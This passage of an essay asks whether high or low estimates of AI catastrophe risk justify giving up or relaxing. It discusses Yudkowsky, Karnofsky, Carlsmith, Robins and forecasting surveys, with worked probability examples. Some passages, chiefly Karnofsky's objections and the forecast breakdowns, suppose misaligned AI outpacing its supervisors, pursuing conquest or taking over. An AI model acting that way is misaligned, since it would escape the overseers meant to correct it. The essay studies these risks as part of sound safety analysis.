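Ancient philosophers called a version of the second step the "idle argument". Cicero gives it in *On Fate*. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, calling a doctor won't change that. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this argument, answering that some events are fated together. If it is fated that Laius will have a son, it can't also be fated that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. In the same way, a patient may be fated to call a doctor and to recover as a result. The outcome can be settled in advance and still depend on what people do, because what they do is settled too.

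Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 90% has made assumptions about how hard other people will work to prevent it. If the estimate is high partly because the forecaster expects most people to do nothing, it can't show that trying to prevent catastrophe would be useless.

Chrysippus's answer doesn't show that effort will work, though. Some illnesses are incurable, and then the doctor makes no difference. Two patients might each have about a 90% chance of dying. The first has a disease that kills 95% of untreated patients and 40% of treated ones, and has only a 10% chance of getting treatment. The second has a disease that kills 90% of patients whether or not they are treated. The first patient should do almost anything to reach a doctor, while the second might prefer to stay at home.

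To treat the risk as fixed, a person needs evidence that it would be about the same under every action open to them. The overall probability can't provide this. They have to consider each action separately, and it's easy to overlook some.

### Working for a tiny chance

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The announcement was a joke, but most of the post was not. In it the overall estimate is itself desperate. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, and that doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". (He was rounding.)

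He advised giving up survival as an emotional goal and aiming to improve the odds instead. He called the improvements "dignity" and measured them in the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds counts as one bit, however low they start. The table shows how this works if humanity begins with a 0.1% chance of survival.

| Bits gained so far | Chance of survival | What one more bit adds |
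|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 3.1% | 2.9 points |
| 9 | 33.9% | 16.7 points |

Ten bits would give humanity about even odds of survival. The first adds almost nothing by itself, but without it the other nine would raise the chance to only 34%. So when survival is unlikely, each person who gives up makes everyone else's work less valuable. Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough bits would add up to survival, but he told readers not to count on it. He expected only a handful of useful projects, and further bad news to offset them.

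Yudkowsky spends much of the post on how not to behave when the odds look this bad. He says readers should not pretend that some hopeful assumption is true, because the people who can use a lucky surprise are those who have been preparing in the real world. They should not lie to keep others calm, because deceived people will be hard to organise if a real opportunity appears. And they should not turn to extreme or unethical schemes, which he thought would fail anyway and use up resources needed for better work.

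He did think the overall odds should affect how hard a person works. He said he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, had partly burned himself out, and was taking some time off now that the odds seemed much worse. That fits the $p(1-p)$ model of effort, in which a given amount of work does the most good near even odds. The model can be a good reason to spend less effort when the odds are very high or very low, but it doesn't show that the right amount is none.

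### How readers took it

Readers reacted very differently. One commenter swore at the idea and said that, on an emotional level, helping humanity die with dignity was "tantamount to giving up". Another was moved to tears and asked for guidance on coping. A third said that the post, together with other reading, had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. A fourth reasoned that trying was hopeless if Yudkowsky was right, so the only hope was that he was wrong and the field was easy or a bit ridiculous.

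A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI pointed out that this last reader had turned "very unlikely to succeed" into "impossible", and then treated "not impossible" as "easy". The colleague also explained, with the approval of Yudkowsky and Soares, that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. Not everyone at MIRI shared Yudkowsky's numbers. In a survey the colleague had run a year earlier, five MIRI researchers gave estimates of the risk ranging from 66% to 98%.

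Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the strategy but disliked the name. To most people, "dying with dignity" means a terminally ill patient accepting death. Ladish found that depressing and preferred "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind works out which cards could still win the game, and plays as if one of them might come up. Ladish thinks this framing keeps hope alive without hiding the odds, though the other may suit some people better.

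The danger is that people will pick a comfortable long shot and bet everything on it. Ladish argues that someone with no realistic way to succeed should look for one instead of settling for the closest substitute. Working on one part of a plan can still make sense when the other parts will probably fail. If the other parts have a 2% chance of all succeeding, raising the chance that one's own part succeeds from 10% to 20% adds 0.2 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. That would be an enormous achievement for one person, even though the plan would still almost certainly fail.

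MIRI responded to its pessimism by changing what it worked on. In a 2024 strategy update, it said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. If one approach looks unlikely to work, that is a reason to try another before concluding that none will.

### Luck and modest effort

Holden Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 with an argument for "success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the groups working on the problem grew no larger or more influential and had no surprising insights. (He noted that there are other risks besides a takeover.)

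In his story, developers first build AI systems of roughly human ability, and these turn out to be safe enough, either because the problem was easy or because fairly simple precautions worked. Those precautions could include training some AI systems to find faults in others, or attacking a system in tests to expose its bad behaviour. Large numbers of these safe systems might then find a way to align stronger AI, produce a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act, or make computer networks secure enough to contain dangerous systems.

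Karnofsky considered three objections and thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. The first is that AI might become far more capable than its supervisors before anyone has safe human-level systems to help. The second is that human-level ability might be hard to get without dangerous ambitions. The third is that a few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumbered them. Even if each objection is probably wrong, it could still be likely that at least one is right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, they are independent, and any one of them would be fatal, humanity has only a 22% chance of escaping all three. That is low, but consistent with his "more than 10%".

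One of Karnofsky's reasons for optimism has also weakened. In 2023, the best models learned mostly by predicting text, with only a little reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. He thought this favoured safety and guessed that it would change for the worse. Reasoning models developed since then use far more reinforcement learning.

Karnofsky argued against relaxing, because things could go many different ways and that is when extra effort matters most. Doubling the odds of survival adds about 8 percentage points if the chance starts at 10%, but only 0.1 points if it starts at 0.1%. His disagreement with Yudkowsky therefore changes the value of the same work about 80-fold, so the overall level of risk matters for this decision.

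How likely catastrophe seems also affects which work looks worthwhile. People who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to focus on buying time and supporting brilliant researchers. Karnofsky thinks that ordinary work on security, standards and public communication also helps, just as a mosquito net with holes still stops some mosquitoes. He suspects the miracle view appeals to people who would rather not do the dull work.

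A pessimist doesn't have to accept Karnofsky's view to be influenced by it. Suppose someone assigns 95% probability to the chance of survival being 0.1%, and 5% to it being 50%. Their overall chance of survival is only 2.6%, but under the $p(1-p)$ model their effort is worth about 13 times as much as if they were certain of the 0.1%. Nearly all the extra value comes from the 5% chance that the pessimistic view is wrong. This calculation still gives that view its 95% weight, rather than assuming it is false. Yudkowsky would object that surprises in hard engineering problems usually make things worse, so even 5% may be too high.

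### What a plan changed

Scott Alexander describes a different way out of despair. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that he had been "in despair" for a year or two because both futures he could see were bad. An uncontrolled burst of AI progress might lead to extinction or rule by a small elite before governments could respond. The alternative was to hold back technological progress, and he thinks doing that usually causes great harm.

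Plan A gave him a third option, a delay that keeps most of AI's benefits. He thinks it should satisfy both people who fear AI and people who want faster progress.

The plan gave people something new to work for, though Alexander doesn't say that it made catastrophe much less likely, and even its co-authors think governments probably won't adopt it. A person can't know that no available action is worth taking without knowing what the actions are, so a new proposal can refute a claim of futility while barely changing p(doom).

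A hopeful story can also make people feel better without making anything more feasible. Plan A assumes an unusually wise American government. Alexander makes a better argument for having a plan when he cites Milton Friedman's observation that real political change happens in crises, when people adopt whatever plausible ideas are ready. On this view, the work may look pointless for years and then matter a lot within a few weeks.

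### When to resign

Giving up is sometimes rational. If winning a card game is worth $100 to a player, and resigning early to do something more enjoyable is worth $1, the player should resign once the chance of winning falls below 1%.

In this game, the chance of winning sets the threshold only because resigning reduces that chance to zero, so playing on adds the whole chance. In a team game, the others keep playing when one person leaves. If the team has a 40% chance of winning with the player and 39.8% without, staying is worth only 20 cents and the player should leave. If the chances are 3% and 1%, staying is worth 2 dollars, and the player should stay even though the team will almost certainly lose.

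Preventing AI catastrophe is much more like the team game, so a person's threshold should depend on the difference they make:

$$\Delta \times V > c,$$

where $V$ is the value they place on avoiding catastrophe and $c$ is what they give up by trying. The overall chance of survival still sets a limit. Nobody can add more to that chance than the whole of what it would be with their help, so if the total is too small to justify the cost, the part due to one person is too.

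The table applies this to a career, assuming that catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and that the career adds 0.0001 to the log-odds of survival, as in the earlier example. In the second row, the alternative is to give $800,000 over a working life to a charity that adds a year of healthy life per $100, assuming that the average person has 40 years left.

| What the person would otherwise get | Difference needed | Give up if the chance of survival is below |
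|---|---|---|
| One life saved for certain | 0.000125 in a million | 1 in 800,000 |
| 8,000 years of healthy life for others | 0.025 in a million | 1 in 4,000 |
| A career so much better that they would accept a 1% risk of death for it | 1 in 100 | Always give up |

The first two rows are for someone who cares equally about everybody. Such a person should usually keep going even at a 99.9% risk of catastrophe, where the career still saves about 800 lives on average. But if the career adds only a tenth as much to the log-odds as assumed, the second threshold rises to 1 in 400.

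The last row is for someone who counts only their own survival. For them the career isn't worth it at *any* level of risk, because even at a 50% risk it would lower their chance of dying by only 25 in a million. One reader of Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that, among newcomers, many people who don't already care deeply about the long-term future won't want to make a great personal sacrifice to raise humanity's chance from 0.1% to 0.2%. That isn't irrational, but their reason for staying out would be just as good if p(doom) were much lower, so it would be a mistake to attribute their decision to hopelessness.

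Giving up one goal can also free someone to pursue a better one. Another commenter imagined a person who decides when young to build a time machine, because it would be immensely valuable, and refuses to admit that the project is failing. That person should give up and perhaps build flying cars instead. Someone who concludes that their line of safety research can't work should leave it for the same reason, but they needn't conclude that everyone else's research will fail too.

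### Do frightening messages discourage people?

Even if despair doesn't follow logically from a high risk, warnings might still cause it. Yudkowsky considered this in 2022 and decided to speak plainly anyway, partly because years of trying not to alarm people hadn't worked. Soares says in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that frank conversations with politicians about superintelligence go better than steering them towards safer subjects such as deepfakes. He recalls a dinner at which others raised AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about a superintelligence killing everyone, perhaps within three years. These are an advocate's recollections, and politicians who agree to such meetings are probably more open than most.

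The survey at Harvard by Kestin and Soares offers a little more evidence. After the talk, 96% of the 89 people who answered both times agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. So hardly anyone left thinking the problem should be ignored. But the survey had no comparison group, and people can call something a global priority while privately thinking it hopeless.

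*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts read short texts about AI safety. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had an effect. Neither survey measured whether people went on to do anything.

Research on climate change has tested behaviour more directly. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention, which used gloomy facts to provoke negative emotions, increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12%, more than any other. Participants could also work through a tedious task to have real trees planted. None of the interventions made people do more of this, and several, including the gloomy one, made them do less.

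Alarm may therefore encourage easy actions more than ones that take effort. But people may also have planted fewer trees simply because they were tired after spending time on an intervention. The gloomy message described how bad climate change is, not how little anyone can do about it. To find out whether a high p(doom) discourages people, an experiment would have to vary the stated risk separately from the stated chance of changing it, then count how many people wrote to a legislator or gave money.

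## Deciding whether a low estimate is a reason to relax

A low estimate can lead people to do nothing, just as a high one can. Someone who puts the overall risk of AI catastrophe at 3% may conclude that things will probably be fine and that the problem needs no more time or money. Whether that follows depends on why the estimate is low. Here are four ways to arrive at 3%:

| Why the estimate is low | How it comes to 3% | What the 3% leaves out |
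|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence probably won't arrive | 5% chance that someone builds it, 60% risk if they do | 60% risk if someone builds it |
| Superintelligence would probably be safe | 90% chance that someone builds it, 3.3% risk if they do | Very little |
| People will probably respond in time | 10% chance that they don't, 30% risk if they don't | 30% risk if nobody responds |
| The question is narrow | 3% chance of extinction by 2035 | 30% chance of any AI catastrophe by 2100 |

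Only the second row gives much reason to relax about the technology itself. Even there, if a catastrophe would kill everyone, a 3% risk means 240 million deaths on average. But a low risk limits what precautions can achieve. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a forum post, lowers its estimate from about 5% to about 1% and now favors trying to understand AI over pushing to slow it down in the next two years. That is reasonable unless the 1% already assumes that governments will slow AI down.

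Thinking that superintelligence is unlikely or distant can justify postponing work that can wait. Suppose a safety programme that starts now would halve the 60% risk in the first row, while one that starts when superintelligence is plainly coming would lower it only to 54%. Starting now removes 1.5 points of overall risk and waiting removes 0.3, although waiting means the programme never has to be run in the 95% of cases where superintelligence never comes. A commenter on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* dismissed the subject because they saw no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. The philosopher Richard Y Chappell replied that it is disproportionately likely to arrive in decades that have already seen extraordinary progress.

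Narrow questions produce some of the lowest published figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while a group of worried experts gave 20%. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. An AI that took permanent control but ran a booming economy and kept a few million people alive wouldn't count. The same sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would do severe harm, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being.

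### Counting on a response

Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of major risks expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A forecast can legitimately include that expectation. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

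But the forecast isn't a reason for the people who would write those rules to relax. In the third row of the table, the 3% risk depends on a 90% chance of a response. If officials see the 3%, lose interest and lower that chance to 50%, the risk rises to 15%. If everyone relaxes, it rises to 30%. A retired teacher can reasonably use the 3% figure, because the risk hardly changes if she stops worrying. A minister deciding whether to draft the rules needs to compare the risk with and without them.

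Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, makes a similar objection to an estimate of 2.6% by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger multiplied the chances that someone builds superintelligence (90%), that ordinary training fails to align it (30%), that better methods fail too (30%), that nobody shuts it down after a near miss (40%) and that it can defeat humanity (80%). Harms calls the step from "we might stop" to a low p(doom) a bad inference. Without the shutdown step, the estimate would be 6.5%. Even at 2.6%, the blogger thinks the world should be doing much more about the risk.

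Companies might also offset a gain in safety by taking more risks. A commenter on *You will be OK*, an essay by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, argues that the owners of an AI company know how much risk they will accept, so they speed up development whenever researchers make AI safer. If that is right, a forecast that assumes better safety research should also assume faster development.

### How one estimate came to 2.76%

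Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, set out every step of a low estimate in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025). He used a list of 11 claims from Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk. Shapira thinks anyone who rejects the case for doom must accept at least one of these claims. Robins combined two of them and did not assign a number to a third, that worrying about doom is bad reasoning. The second column shows his revised figures from *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026).

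| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People would catch and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% |
| Researchers can align superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
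| Aligned superintelligence would bring peace | 80% | 80% |
| Misaligned superintelligence would spare us | 1% | 1% |

For a misaligned AI to take over, every claim except the one about peace has to be false. The 2025 figures give

$$0.85 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.50 \times 0.80 \times 0.99 \approx 18.5\%.$$

They also leave a 61% chance of a superintelligence that doesn't try to take over. Robins gave that case a one-in-five chance of turning out badly anyway, which adds 12.2 points. The total is about 30.6%, and two-fifths of it comes from futures that may be bad without being an AI catastrophe.

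He then cut the total by more than nine-tenths. He multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and top officials seemed unworried too. These numbers were meant to be Bayes factors, which measure how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. A Bayes factor multiplies the odds, though, and Robins multiplied the probability. Done correctly, the calculation gives

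$$\frac{0.306}{0.694} \times 0.09 \approx 0.040, \quad\text{or a probability of about } 3.8\%.$$

The difference is small here, but under his method even someone who began certain of doom would end up at 9%.

The factors also overlap. Superforecasters may be calm partly because developers and officials are, and officials may be calm because forecasters are. Dropping the 0.6 to avoid double-counting raises the result to 6.2%. The 0.2 also relied on the 0.12% from the adversarial collaboration, which set out to recruit people who disagreed about AI risk, so a typical group of superforecasters might have answered differently.

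By August 2026 Robins considered his use of these factors "completely wrong". His estimate before any adjustment was now 42.2%. He averaged it with the superforecasters' latest figure of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050, giving theirs 60% of the weight, and got 17.42%. Very little of the increase came from the new figures in the table, which would have produced only 3.8% with the old factors. He acknowledged that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead, and he calls the choice largely arbitrary. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights gives about 4.9%, so whether his estimate is reassuring or alarming depends on that choice.

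### Multiplying many steps

Harms's wider complaint is that the 2.6% reflects what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any story looks unlikely if someone breaks it into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability. For example, ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%.

Small errors in the steps compound. Raising each of the blogger's five probabilities by ten percentage points would give a result of 7.2%, and lowering each by ten would give 0.7%.

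The steps may also depend on each other more than the estimate assumes. If ordinary training fails to align a superintelligence, that is evidence that alignment is hard, so better methods are more likely to fail too. The blogger says that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, but Harms doubts that the blogger adjusted the probabilities enough. Raising the chance that better methods fail from 30% to 70% would raise the overall estimate from 2.6% to 6%.

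Catastrophe may also happen in other ways. The blogger separately gives about an 8% chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Those outcomes are AI catastrophes too, so the full estimate is closer to 10%.

Multiplication can also make the risk look too high. Harms gives the example of someone who assigns a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence to each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable for any one of them, and ends up with a 63% chance of doom. Breaking an estimate into steps is still useful because other people can see which step they dispute, but the product is less reliable than its decimal places make it look.

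### Supporting safety at 3%

Robins never treated his low estimate as a reason to relax. In a companion post, he argued that people don't have to be "doomers" to support AI safety. He valued humanity's survival at a quadrillion dollars or more, and concluded that someone who puts the extinction risk at one in a thousand should be willing to pay a trillion dollars to fight it.

Removing the *whole* risk would be worth a trillion dollars. If spending a trillion removed only a tenth of the risk, the benefit would be worth 100 billion dollars and the money would be badly spent. Robins's second argument, that his figure might be far too low, doesn't depend on what the money achieves. A year later, he thought the figure had been far too low.

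A reader asked why someone with such a low p(doom) didn't want to speed AI up. Robins answered with hypothetical figures: if superintelligence carried a 3% risk in 2027 and a 2% risk in 2028, he would wait the extra year. For waiting to be better, the one-point reduction in risk has to outweigh the harm from the delay. About 0.8% of people die in an ordinary year, so waiting is slightly better even for someone who counts only deaths among people now alive. It is worse in Bostrom's model, where 2.5% die each year.

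### Expecting to become more worried

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then, which implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened than that if he were actually facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, so he more than doubled his estimate.

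Carlsmith calls this problem predictable updating. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone's estimate is $p$, and they think there is a probability $q$ that it will one day be at least $x$ times as high. Those futures alone contribute $qxp$ to the average, so

$$p \ge qxp, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad q \le \frac{1}{x}.$$

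Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% should think there is at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 10%. If they can easily imagine reaching 10% after seeing a few more impressive AI systems, their estimate should already be above 1%. Carlsmith also imagines a sceptic who stays below 0.1% because no leading journal has published the case for doom. If there is a 10% chance that one will, and the sceptic would then go above 1%, the sceptic's current estimate is too low.

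Some increases in a risk estimate are reasonable to expect. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passenger. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. The passenger's risk of dying is 8% now and will probably rise to 10%, because there is an 80% chance that no sign will appear.

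The same thing can happen on a much larger scale with AI. Someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving, and catastrophe a 50% chance if it does, puts the overall risk at 5% today. If it becomes clear that superintelligence is coming, that estimate will rise to 50%, even if the person has learned nothing new about alignment. This doesn't break the rule, because the tenfold rise has only a one-in-ten chance of happening. But waiting for the 50% before supporting safety research would be a mistake, because there might be little time left to do any.

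Many low estimates date from before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. The person at 5% had given superintelligence a 10% chance and put the risk at 50% if it was built. If they now give superintelligence a 60% chance, their estimate should have risen to 30%. It could stay at 5% only if they had also cut the risk from a built superintelligence to about 8%, which would take a lot of good news about alignment. Robins's unadjusted estimate rose much less, from 37.5% to 42.2%, because he had already given AGI by 2040 an 85% chance.

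Superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average answer rose by 0.20 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters. Robins notes that superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Their older estimates of catastrophe may therefore have been low partly because they expected weaker AI. This evidence is only suggestive, since well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes surprised, and a more important technology isn't necessarily more dangerous.

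The rule also assumes that people will judge the evidence sensibly when they see it. A person with a phobia of flying knows they will overestimate the danger once they are on board, and shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith trusts his future self more than that, because his future self will have seen more evidence. He also warns against keeping an old estimate to stay consistent. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now believes 10% should admit the mistake. The limits apply equally to pessimists, so a person who is 99.99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

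### When 10% feels low

How low an estimate feels also depends on the people around you. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a talk about how developers might align very powerful AI if it arrived soon. He later regretted sounding so relaxed. He thought that if companies followed this kind of plan within the next ten years, the chance of an AI takeover was roughly 10–20%, and that imposing such a risk on the world was totally unacceptable.

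He explained that 10–20% had come to feel low because his own estimate had once been far higher and he spent much of his time arguing with people who were more pessimistic. Conversations with two colleagues made him notice this. He came to think it plausible that people worried about a takeover should aim for enough coordination to bring the risk down to about 1%.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the same gap between AI researchers and everyone else. Inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for being very uncertain about a new technology, but almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A person can avoid this effect by deciding how much risk is acceptable before hearing anyone else's estimate.

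### The case for relaxing

There is a better argument for ignoring very low estimates. One forum commenter, who suspects that the risk is below 0.1%, is nervous about expected-value calculations at that level, where people probably can't tell whether their estimate should be 0.09% or several orders of magnitude lower. The same commenter thinks it is a serious error to call 1% low, since it means 80 million deaths on average.

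However, uncertainty about the order of magnitude isn't enough to make the risk negligible. If 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% are all equally likely, the average is still 0.028%, or about 2.2 million deaths. The objection works only if the estimates carry so little information that even the top of the range is arbitrary. Carlsmith gives the example of a person pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, who might say one in $10^{50}$ and a moment later one in $10^{40}$, without having learned anything. AI catastrophe has much more evidence and argument behind it than that, but an estimate of one in five million, which Carlsmith attributes to Thorstad, is hard to distinguish from one in five hundred million. The commenter wasn't sure the objection succeeds anyway, because the long future that a catastrophe would destroy might outweigh it.

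Barak's case for relaxing in *You will be OK* doesn't depend on such a small number. He argues that if some chance of doom is beyond a person's control, they should concentrate on the futures they can affect. Americans and Russians went about their lives during the Cold War despite a real risk of nuclear war. He thinks companies and societies should worry as long as the probability is clearly above zero, while individuals should spend most of their time not worrying as long as it is clearly below one. He says he isn't calling for complacency, and that governments and AI companies, including his own, should prepare for the worst.

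This is good advice about worrying, and it would be just as good if the risk were 60%. One commenter who thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone said that feeling the danger deeply got in the way of reducing it. So people can follow the advice and dwell less on the risk, whatever its size, while still working to reduce it.

Barak's title goes further than the advice, and he added a note conceding that "I believe that you will most likely be OK" would have been more accurate. Several young readers said that he hadn't addressed their worries about jobs and money, problems which could arise without a catastrophe. Another reader pointed out that people wear seatbelts and avoid smoking because of risks far below 50%. Barak agreed that people should take sensible precautions where they have some control.

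People can be wrong about how much control they have. One reader gave the Cold War as an example, arguing that countries spent far too little on preparing to recover from a nuclear war, partly because people assumed that either it wouldn't happen or everyone would die. The reader thought simple preparations such as larger food stocks could have saved many lives.
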